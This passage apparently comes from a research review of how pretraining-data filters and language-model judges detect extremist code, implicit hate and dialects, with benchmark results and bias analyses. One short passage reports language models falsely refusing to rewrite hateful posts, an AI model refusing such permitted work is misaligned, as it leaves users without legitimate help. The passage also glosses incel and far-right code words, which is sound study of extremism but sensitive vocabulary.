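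Incels also build many of their words from a few reusable parts, which makes the words easier to spot. Of the 1,401 terms, 570 contain "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". For example, "chad", meaning an attractive man, appears in "chadface" and "chadsplaining", and *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026), a study of online misogyny, lists "ricecel" for an East or Southeast Asian incel. A model that has learned the parts can recognise new compounds. Without these 570 terms, the best F1 fell from 80.0% to 71.0%, although some of that drop occurred because there were fewer real terms left to find.

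Knowing the parts helped much less with meaning. Llama 3.3 defined the compounds about as well as other incel terms, and sometimes traced "cel" to "excel". Stormfront's users rely more on abbreviations and symbols, which seems to explain the difference between the forums in the last row of the table. Context doesn't reveal what the letters in "KLASP" stand for, and Llama wrongly expanded them as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". The incels' vocabulary seems designed more to show membership than to hide anything, so their posts usually contain enough clues to a term's meaning.

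Llama defined 44.7% of the incel terms correctly when told only that each word was in-group language from an online conversation. When it was also given the forum's name, an explanation of the research and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. For Stormfront, one post brought most of the improvement. The posts didn't help with "Apache", a transphobic joke on these forums, because all ten were about helicopters.

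A filter usually sees one page at a time, which is closer to the harder condition. When asked to translate "the movie is about normies roping and mentalcels going ER", Llama wrote that average people were forming romantic relationships, but the sentence refers to suicide and mass murder. A developer could reduce such errors by searching the corpus for other uses of an unfamiliar word and showing them to the model, though this would take more computing.

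Newer models also benefit from context. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested models on queer slang, some of which began as a way for people to recognise one another safely. They checked 50 definitions by hand for each model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% right when given only the term, and 100% when also given a sentence and a label identifying the term as queer slang. Llama 4 Scout went from 64% to 90%. Without context, the models tended to give words such as "bear" their everyday meaning.

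Models can be much better than human outsiders at understanding in-group code. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, chose 100 hard messages from Discord chats about cybercrime. Three graduate students understood about 3 on average without context and 5 with the 40 surrounding messages. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, understood 37 without context and 58 with it. With the full chat history, web searches and a language model's help, the students understood 63. That figure is probably inflated, because the reference answers came from a later discussion among the same students. The messages concerned crime rather than ideology, but the results suggest that people who label training examples for a filter will miss much in-group code unless they can look it up.

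### What removing extremist text costs

A model can learn what "going ER" means only if its training data makes the meaning clear. Developers remove toxic text so that models won't produce it, but *IYKYK* points out that this may also make models worse at recognising extremist language. If developers use a language model trained on little in-group code to filter the next crawl, it may let more of that code through.

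The team added extremist text to a model's training data rather than removing it. They further trained XLM-T, a small model already trained on social media posts, to fill in missing words in about nine million posts from each forum. Then they taught it to label texts, most of them jihadist or far-right, by how urgently someone should intervene and how radical the writer was. The scores below are F1 averaged over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

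| Further training | Urgency of intervention | Level of radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incel posts | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront posts | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 |

Further training on incel posts helped even though the labelled texts came mainly from other ideologies. When the model also learned to name the ideology, incel posts raised the radicalisation score by 5.2 points, the largest gain in English. The researchers tried many combinations, so the largest gain is probably partly due to chance. In French, the same further training on forum posts lowered scores about as often as it raised them, which is unsurprising since the forums are mostly in English. In a separate test on hate speech, Stormfront posts improved detection of hatred against immigrants by about one point, and incel posts did the same for hatred against women.

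These gains are modest, and results from a small classifier may not apply to a large model trained on trillions of words. Experiments that remove toxic text from pretraining test the downsides of filtering more directly. Still, the incel and Stormfront results support the team's proposal to use one model for writing text and another, trained on extremist material, for monitoring it.

Current corpora still contain some of this material. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, used language models to search 200,000 random documents from the first Dolma corpus for extremism. They concluded that the full corpus probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. When Mattheis, an extremism specialist, read 30 of the documents the models flagged, 10 were extremist and another 6 were hateful without using extremist narratives. Others were news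 reports or texts whose political context was unclear. The researchers treat their estimate as a minimum because they had no good way to count the documents the models missed, which could easily include coded texts. They leave open whether developers should remove extremist text as thoroughly as possible or keep it with proper context.

Models can learn a code from pages that explain it instead of from posts that use it. Incels maintain an online glossary of their terms, the Anti-Defamation League explains "KLASP" on its website, and Wiktionary has an entry for "go ER". A developer could keep such pages and remove the forum posts, which might preserve much of the knowledge without the constant advocacy. But a blocklist of code words would do the opposite, because a glossary contains nearly all the listed words.

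## How far classifiers and language-model judges get

Software that scores a whole text could in principle tell a glossary of incel terms from a post by an incel, because the context often shows whether the author is explaining a view or promoting it. Developers can use a small classifier, a guard model (a language model trained to label texts as safe or unsafe under a written policy), or a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The larger models do much better than a word list, at least in languages they support well, but many of them still miss politely worded hostility.

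### How a toxicity classifier learns

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect texts and have people label each one as toxic or harmless. A program then adjusts a set of weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest version, every word has one weight:

*P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + the weights of all the words in the text*

The number b reflects how common toxic texts are overall. Suppose people label 10,000 comments from a site and find 1,000 of them toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 100 comments, of which 80 are toxic, because most people who mention gay men on the site do so to insult them. These counts give "gay" a weight of about 3.6 and b a value of about −2.2. If every other word has a weight of zero, "I am a gay man" scores 0.80, and "Those families will never be loyal to this country" scores 0.10.

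Most newer classifiers start from a language model such as Google's BERT, which represents a word differently depending on the words around it. Such a classifier can learn that "gay" is harmless in one sentence and part of an insult in another, but only if the labelled texts include enough harmless sentences with the word. Otherwise, it can treat the word itself as a warning sign and still make few errors in training. The early model behind Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs, rated "I am a gay man" as toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Classifiers can learn to treat features of a dialect as warning signs in the same way, and the labels also reflect the beliefs of the people who assigned them.

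### HateCheck

A classifier that relies on such shortcuts can still do well on texts held back from its training data, because those texts contain the same shortcuts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of short English test sentences, to expose these shortcuts. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and drew up 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them. Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates like those that Mendelsohn and colleagues borrowed, filled with the names of seven groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people.

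The table gives Perspective's results on some of the tests.

| Test | Example | Correct label | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Implicit derogation | "I'd rather die than date [group]." | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Harmless profanity | Swearing about lost keys | Harmless | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | Harmless | 84.1% |
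| Praise | "[group] are great." | Harmless | 54.0% |
| Protest that quotes hate | Calling a quoted insult hurtful | Harmless | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | Harmless | 3.8% |

Perspective handled swearing well but classified nearly every sentence that defended a group's right to live as hateful. Its training data presumably contained a lot of harmless swearing and few sentences that put a group's name next to "die" without malice. Two classifiers built on BERT did worse on neutral mentions of groups, getting 20.6% and 58.7% right. A fourth classifier, SiftNinja, got about 96% of the sentences defending a group's right to live right, but only because it flagged so little, and it missed every case of implicit derogation.

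The test sentences in HateCheck average about nine words. Röttger and colleagues left out anything that requires outside context, and they left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. The suite therefore tests the clear cases. A system that fails it is relying on surface features, but one that passes may still miss a dog whistle or a hateful essay written politely.

### The end of Perspective API

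Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and is not directly helping users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 29 of which used it to filter training data. They describe two problems with using it to filter web pages. First, it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, about 80 words, which Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention. An essay that opened politely could get a low score whatever followed, unless the developer split it into shorter pieces first. Second, Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A developer who kept the same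 threshold would have filtered differently from one year to the next without knowing it.

The replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, as happened with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions, and have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them.

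### What guard models and judges add

A guard model is a language model trained further on examples labelled under a safety policy. Most guard models are meant to check what people ask a chatbot and what it replies. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". A language-model judge needs no such training, because the developer puts a definition of the harm in a prompt with the text and asks for a label.

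Pretrained classifiers and language-model judges are both trained on far more text than any set of labelled comments contains. They may already associate "roping" with its incel meaning, and they can process negation and detect when an insult is in quotation marks. A developer can also change a judge's definition of what to filter by editing the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people rarely track prompt versions.

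The definition of extremism can greatly affect how many documents a model flags. In their search for extremist documents in the Dolma corpus, Nikolaev and Mattheis tested four models with three definitions. The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance in order to destroy other people's rights or replace liberal democracy. The researcher Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed without hostile action against another. Schmid, another researcher, lists typical traits, such as intolerance and a preference for violence over persuasion. Each model also received a prompt with all three definitions and had to flag any document that met at least one. The counts are out of 200,000 documents.

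| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK | Any of the three | Of those, confirmed by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 | 1,058 | 587 | 1,262 | 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 | 680 | 519 | 986 | 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 | 329 | 315 | 526 | 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 | 205 | 195 | 390 | 217 |

Llama flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than when a document could meet any of the three definitions, which makes no sense if it was applying them. The number flagged under "any of the three" varied more than threefold across models. The counts were much closer after a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, checked the flagged documents. That is partly because the same second model was used each time, and two models can agree and still be wrong. Of the 30 documents that Mattheis read, nearly half were neither extremist nor hateful, though both models had flagged them.

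Five of the ten documents found with the British definition were extremist, compared with three of ten for Schmid's and two of ten for Berger's. The ten found with Berger's also included four hateful texts without extremist narratives. A developer who wants to remove both kinds would have been right about five or six documents out of ten with any of the definitions, though samples of ten are too small to rank the definitions.

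### Five systems in eleven languages

The most direct comparison of word lists, classifiers and guard models is *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026), which tested whether these systems can tell implicit hate from harmless sentences that look like it. The paper used the English HateCheck and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), for which native speakers wrote similar tests in ten more languages.

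The test set for each language had 138 to 145 sentences of implicit hate and 882 to 973 harmless sentences that mention groups, quote hate to oppose it, negate a hateful statement, or contain swearing aimed at no one. The harmless English sentences also included some with reclaimed slurs. The slower guard models were tested on all the hateful sentences and at least 418 of the harmless ones in each language.

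The five systems were:

- HurtLex, a list of offensive words in over fifty languages, from which the researchers removed very common words
- a toxicity classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model that the Apertus developers also used
- Qwen3Guard in a small version with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model)
- Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters
- PolyGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 17 languages including all those tested

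For the four systems that produce scores, the researchers calculated how often a random hateful sentence scores above a random harmless one. The word list produces no scores, so they used its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hateful sentences it flags and the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure. In English, the list flagged 39.3% of the hateful sentences and left 47.3% of the harmless ones unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 0.43. The researchers also calculated balanced accuracy for individual native speakers, using labels collected when the tests were written.

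| System | English | Average of eight other languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

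Across the eleven languages, the word list scored 0.43 to 0.53 and the toxicity classifier 0.52 to 0.64. The classifier was not much better than the list, and in English it was close to chance. The two larger guard models were far better in nine languages, but they were barely better than the small one in Arabic and no better in Hindi. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful.

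A ranking score doesn't show which mistakes a system makes at the threshold where it actually runs. The next table does, for two languages.

| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
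| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The word list covers little Arabic, so it flagged few harmless Arabic sentences but also caught no Arabic hate. It therefore seems fairest to Arabic speakers if only false positives are counted. In other languages it caught some implicit hate, largely through words like "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives. PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but only by flagging most of the harmless sentences as well. In Arabic it flagged even more harmless sentences and still missed about one hateful sentence in six.

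These error rates would be lower on ordinary web pages, because the researchers chose harmless sentences that are easy to mistake for hate. They also ran the guard models outside their intended task, which is judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The sentences come from templates, with only about 20 per language for implicit hate. The native English speakers score so high partly because HateCheck kept only sentences on which most of them agreed. However, the suite has been public for years, so the four trained systems may have seen it in training, which would inflate their scores.

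All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq AB, a Swedish company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it. They tested none of its products and have published their code and results. The comparison supports their claim that current systems rely on the form of a sentence. It doesn't test their further claim that software built to recognise behaviour would treat languages more equally, a claim in which the company has an interest.

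### Tests of newer judges

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) measured how much detection drops when the same hostile view is worded more politely. They took 4,745 hateful posts from earlier datasets and produced three versions of each. The first argues for the same conclusion from widely shared values such as public safety, the second refers to the group only indirectly, and the third reads like a social media post full of disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows how many each system flagged as hateful.

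| System | Original posts | Reasoned argument | Group named indirectly | Insinuating post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Four small open language models, average | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Three guard models, average | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Three older classifiers, average | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |

The main test contained no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The subtlest versions may also have lost some of their hostility. When three trained annotators checked 500 of the insinuating posts, they accepted only 64% as valid examples by majority vote. If the same share of all the insinuating posts is valid, GPT-5 mini, which flagged 49.8% of them, caught between 22% and 78% of the valid ones, depending on how many of the posts it flagged were invalid. Even 78% is well below the 91.6%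 it caught of the original posts.

Su and colleagues also gave three small models the unstated premise of each text, for instance that the group harms the community. With the premise, one of them, Qwen3-4B, flagged 92.4% of the insinuating posts, up from 23.0%. The jump is unsurprising because the premise is close to being the hateful claim itself. Still, it suggests that the model recognises a hostile claim once it is explicit, but mostly fails to infer it from the text.

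Judges also react to group names, as older classifiers do. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked nine language models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive words. The models refused most often on the dataset with the most group names, up to 32.5% of the time, compared with at most about 20% on the other two. The researchers think the names are the likely cause, but they did not isolate their effect, and refusing to rewrite a text is different from mislabelling it.

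*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) compared how well several models detect coded language in Chinese online reviews, where it is not usually hateful. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but flagged more ordinary ones by mistake, and a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

The evidence on propaganda comes from a trained detector, not a general language-model judge. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) tested the detector on propaganda and ordinary articles written by three language models. It recognised 99% of the propaganda by GPT-4o and Mistral 3, and 77% of Llama 3.1's. It also flagged 24.5% of Mistral's ordinary articles and 14.4% of Llama's, but none of GPT-4o's. Llama's flagged ordinary articles used more rhetorical techniques on average than its unflagged ones (2.6 against 2.2), so the detector apparently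 reacts to an emphatic style and could also flag a heated article written for a good cause.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably score higher, since the larger guard models beat the small one in most languages, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Rare hate among ordinary posts

Test sets like these contain far more hate than the web does. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled from all those posted on one day in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful, close to the share that GPT-4o found in C4 and Common Crawl. The team tried the best available classifier for each of eight languages, usually Perspective, and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision.

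Many false positives were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, or tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it. The researchers also searched all 375 million tweets from that day for nine phrases that explicitly call for killing a group, and judged only 5 of the 90 matches to be real calls for violence.

The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Since 0.29% of all the tweets were hateful, roughly 4.5% of those in the top slice were (0.5 × 0.29 / 3.2). Tonneau and colleagues see this as useful for a platform, because moderators can read the top slice and ignore most of the rest. A developer who deleted the slice would lose about 21 harmless texts for every hateful one. That may be acceptable when text is plentiful, as with the 5% that the Apertus developers gave up, unless the harmless texts come mainly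 from certain groups of people.

### What it would cost to judge everything

Dolma has about three trillion tokens. Nikolaev and Mattheis, who used models small enough to run on a single large graphics processor, call an analysis of the whole corpus impossible. A company could spend more. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, having a language-model judge read the corpus would cost $3 million, and at $0.10 it would cost $300,000. The judge also has to read its instructions, including the definition, with every document, so instructions as long as the average document would double the cost.

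A developer can save most of this by using a cheap classifier to pick the documents worth judging. If the classifier passed on 3.2% of the text, the bill at $1 per million would fall from $3 million to $96,000. But hateful documents that the classifier ranked low would never reach the judge. On Twitter, this would have excluded half of the hateful posts, and coded or courteous texts are likely to be overrepresented in that half. EarShot, a system for finding new dog whistles, had the same problem when it used a hate speech classifier to choose candidates.

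A developer could also train a less compute-intensive model to imitate the judge, as Gold and colleagues did when they graded ELMOD's data for quality. But if 0.2% of pages are hateful, a random sample as large as theirs would contain only about 2,800 examples, spread over many ideologies and groups.

### The limit on judging by text alone

Better models and more money cannot remove one kind of error. Suppose people use a certain sentence in a coded sense 30% of the time and in its ordinary sense 70% of the time, and the wording is identical. A judge that sees only the sentence has no way to tell the copies apart. If it keeps them all, it is wrong about 30% of them. If it deletes a fraction *q* of them at random, its error rate is:

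*error = 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × q = 0.3 + 0.4q*

If 30% of a sentence's uses are coded, a rule that reads only the wording makes the fewest errors by keeping every copy, and it is still wrong 30% of the time. More generally, if a share *p* of the uses is coded, the lowest possible error rate is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. This calculation treats misses and false positives as equally bad. A developer who thinks a miss is more than 7/3 times as bad as a false positive should delete every copy, even though about 70% of those deletions will be mistakes.

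In a non-political example from Sabadin and colleagues, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an adult stranger writes it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when an older sister writes it to protect a surprise present. Language-model judges can also lack the context they need. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) examines posts officially labelled antisemitic that eight models had passed as harmless. In some cases the model's explanation cited a lack of context, and the researchers agreed that more was needed, despite the label.

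Most pretraining documents are longer than a tweet, and a defender of text-only judges can reply that a long text usually supplies its own context. The reply is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a document contains the ambiguous sentence along with three other clues, each five times as common in documents that use the sentence in its coded sense. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five for each:

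*odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 54, which is a probability of about 98%*

The probability is 68% with one clue and 91% with two. An ordinary document would contain few of the clues, so their absence would also be evidence. The 30% limit applies to judging the sentence alone, and it is much lower for a judge that reads the whole page.

Reading for context fails when the clues are missing, for example because the text is short, as forum posts and comments usually are. Careful writers, including most people who use dog whistles, also leave clues out, so reading more of their text helps little. One of the 30 documents that Mattheis read seemed written to make extreme ideas look normal, and she notes that people often design such texts to stay within the rules.

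Sometimes the clues are missing from the text the judge receives, like the photograph in the Willie Horton advertisement. Four of Mattheis's documents concerned local politics outside Europe and North America, and she could not classify them without knowing the situation there, even though some documents in the sample ran to four pages. A few others were conversations that had lost the breaks between posts, so several people looked like one author. Developers cause some of these losses when they cut documents into pieces or remove the name of the site. They can reverse those losses, but they would then have to store and process more text.

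The limit matters somewhat less for training data than for moderation. A moderator wants to know what the writer meant, but a language model in training receives only the text, so identical copies of a sentence affect it in the same way whoever wrote them. The developer needs to know whether the model will connect the sentence with its coded meaning after training on the rest of the corpus, and a judge that reads one document at a time cannot determine that.

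## The removal of minority dialects and of talk about identity

Word lists and toxicity classifiers remove harmless writing in some dialects far more often than in others, and they also remove a lot of harmless writing about certain groups. This is called *over-filtering*. A developer with plenty of text could lose 5% of it without much harm if the harmless part came evenly from all writers, but it usually comes more from some groups than from others.

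Most of the evidence concerns African American English, which has over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Its grammar differs from that of standard English in regular ways. Speakers can leave out "is", as in "She at the library studying", and use "be" for habitual actions, as in "He be driving".

### Dialect in the C4 corpus

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with and without the word list to see whose English the list had removed. They considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect with a model that other researchers had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census figures on race and ethnicity. In effect, the model had learned which words are common in tweets from places where many Black, Hispanic or white people live. It gives a document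 a probability for each of four varieties of English: African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned and other. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable variety.

The list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for other English.

A filter like this shrinks a dialect's share of the corpus as well as the number of documents. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and the list removes 42% of its documents but only 7.6% of all documents, as the document counts for C4 imply. Then:

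*new share = 0.1% × (1 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.076) ≈ 0.06%*

The example is close to the filtered C4, where 0.07% of documents were classed as African American English and 97.8% as White-aligned.

The comparison covers only the word list, because both versions of C4 had already passed the language detector. Earlier research found that such detectors often misidentify African American English, so C4 may have lost dialect pages at that step, and the 42% wouldn't include them.

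### What native speakers found

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the same dialect model on 12 corpora and then had people check its choices. They counted 447,032 African American English documents in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, which implies that the blocklist removed 37%, slightly below the earlier figure.

Three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics or language technology, then read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the model had selected and judged whether each contained any recognisable feature of the dialect.

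| Probability given by the dialect model | Documents in C4 | Texts in which native speakers found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The model was least accurate where it assigned the highest probabilities. Many of the texts without dialect were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. A page of rappers' names probably resembles the tweets the model was trained on more than an ordinary paragraph by a speaker of the dialect does. The table also covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents. Nobody checked the rest, which the model gave a probability below 0.5.

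The 42% is therefore the removal rate for text that the model classified as African American English, and well under half of the checked texts were actually in that dialect. The rate for real dialect could be higher or lower. One piece of evidence suggests it is higher, because the native speakers found the dialect more often in texts that the list had removed than in texts it had kept. For example, if the list removes 420 of 1,000 selected documents, and 55% of the removed texts and 35% of the kept ones contain real dialect (both figures invented), then 434 texts contain real dialect and the list has removed 231 of them, or 53%.

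However, the model surely misses pages by speakers who write mostly standard English with an occasional dialect feature. These pages may contain fewer listed words, in which case counting them would lower the rate.

A separate test supports the view that the blocklist removes real dialect as well as lists of rappers. Deas and colleagues used software to detect 17 grammatical constructions of African American English, such as the habitual "be", in the selected texts, and all 17 were less frequent after filtering. Leaving out "is" was the most common construction before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. The exact removal rate for African American English is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the 6.2% for White-aligned English.

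The text that remains after filtering is also a poor sample of how people speak. At least 12% of the selected documents in the filtered C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers judged that 51% of the texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and some were from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

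### Later corpora and filters

The other corpora also contain little African American English, at least by the dialect model's estimate. It makes up 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, about 0.12% in Dolma and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a large collection that its makers left mostly unfiltered. FineWeb has about 0.03%, but FineWeb-Edu, the pages of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, has only 0.0009%. If these estimates are roughly right, selecting for education cut the dialect's share about thirtyfold, whereas the C4 list cut it by less than half. Teaching material is seldom in dialect, so a developer who replaces the word list with a filter for educational value may end up with much less dialect.

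Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters that developers have used or proposed. They included language detectors, a toxicity classifier, classifiers that compare a page with Wikipedia or other trusted text, and language models that rate quality. The researchers took texts from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect model classed as African American English with a probability of at least 0.8, and an equal number that it classed as White-aligned with the same confidence. They put every filter's scores on a common scale, where a higher score means the filter is more likely to keep the text:

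*z = (score − average score) / standard deviation*

Thirteen of the 16 filters gave African American English a lower average score. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their example of good text.

A lower average score makes removal more likely, but the number of texts a developer loses depends on the filter's threshold, which the test didn't include. The test also used only texts with a dialect probability of 0.8 or more, and native speakers had found dialect in less than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low scores went to lists of search terms, which a quality filter should reject.

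A second experiment used more reliable material, namely transcripts of conversations with speakers of the dialect, along with tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above both other sources. The experiment had no standard English for comparison, so it can't show a bias, but it suggests that the style of tweets and lyrics lowers the filters' scores at least as much as dialect grammar does. Transcripts of everyday conversation are rare on the web, where tweets and lyrics are common.

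Few developers check for such effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and singled out the Dolma developers for assessing their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

### How classifiers come to penalise a dialect

Toxicity classifiers learn from labels assigned by people, who can mistake a dialect for rudeness. In 2019, two research teams, led by Maarten Sap and Thomas Davidson, examined racial bias in the datasets used to train these classifiers. According to Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025), Sap's team found a strong link between features of African American English and the label "toxic" in every dataset it examined, even though nothing in the dialect itself is abusive. Later work by Sap and others connected such labels to the annotators' own beliefs.

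An invented example shows how small a bias in the labels is enough. Suppose annotators mark 10% of ordinary tweets as toxic but 30% of tweets with the word "finna" (meaning "about to"), because some of them read the word as aggressive. In the simple classifier described earlier, where every word has one weight, "finna" gets a weight of about 1.35:

*ln(0.3 / 0.7) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.35*

A harmless tweet scores 0.10 if all its words have a weight of zero. Adding "finna" raises the score to 0.30, and adding a second dialect word of the same weight raises it to 0.62, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Because the weights add up, even a mild dislike of the dialect among annotators can cause this.

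Ghimire measured the effect in toxic-bert, an older open classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released. On 10,000 tweets in each variety, its average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English. The evidence is weak, however. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so some of the gap may reflect real insults. Ghimire also chose the tweets with the dialect model that Deas and colleagues found unreliable. One tweet that it classed as African American English with 90% probability consists only of "Smh", an abbreviation of "shaking my head" that people of every background use.

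A classifier can also penalise a dialect because it saw too little of it in training. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested the text filters that check requests to image generators. They used a language model to translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests from standard English into five other varieties. The table gives results for two of the filters, NSFW-T (an open classifier) and OpenAI's moderation service.

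| Variety of English | Harmless requests that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful requests that OpenAI's service caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless requests in African American English as in standard English. OpenAI's service missed more harmful requests in African American English than in standard English, though the difference is only a few points. Filters may therefore harm speakers of a dialect in two ways, by deleting their harmless text and by letting through abuse written in the same dialect. Random spelling mistakes that changed the text's numerical representation as much as the dialects did hardly altered how many harmless requests NSFW-T flagged, so it was reacting to features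 of the dialects and not just to unfamiliar text.

Kim and colleagues then retrained a classifier of the same design as NSFW-T. When they trained it on standard English alone, its false positive rate for dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. The gap disappeared when they trained it on equal amounts of all six varieties, and was only about 0.1 points when dialects made up 1% of the training examples. This is encouraging for developers, because a small number of labelled dialect examples is much easier to collect than a balanced set. But the same translation program produced the training and test requests, and real speakers vary more than its output does. The researchers did not have native speakers check the translations.

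Several audits of chatbots have a similar problem because they relied on a set of African American English tweets that crowd workers had "translated" into standard English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the workers' instructions included changing vocabulary and formality too. A model that treats the two versions differently may therefore be reacting to informal writing instead of dialect. The models may still be biased, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

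### Pages about gay people

Filters also remove standard English because of its subject. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for 22 patterns that match words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each one they calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between a page mentioning the word and the list removing the page:

*PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]*

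The result is zero if a word's presence on a page is unrelated to the page's removal, and positive if pages with the word are removed more often than average. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above the words for race and ethnicity.

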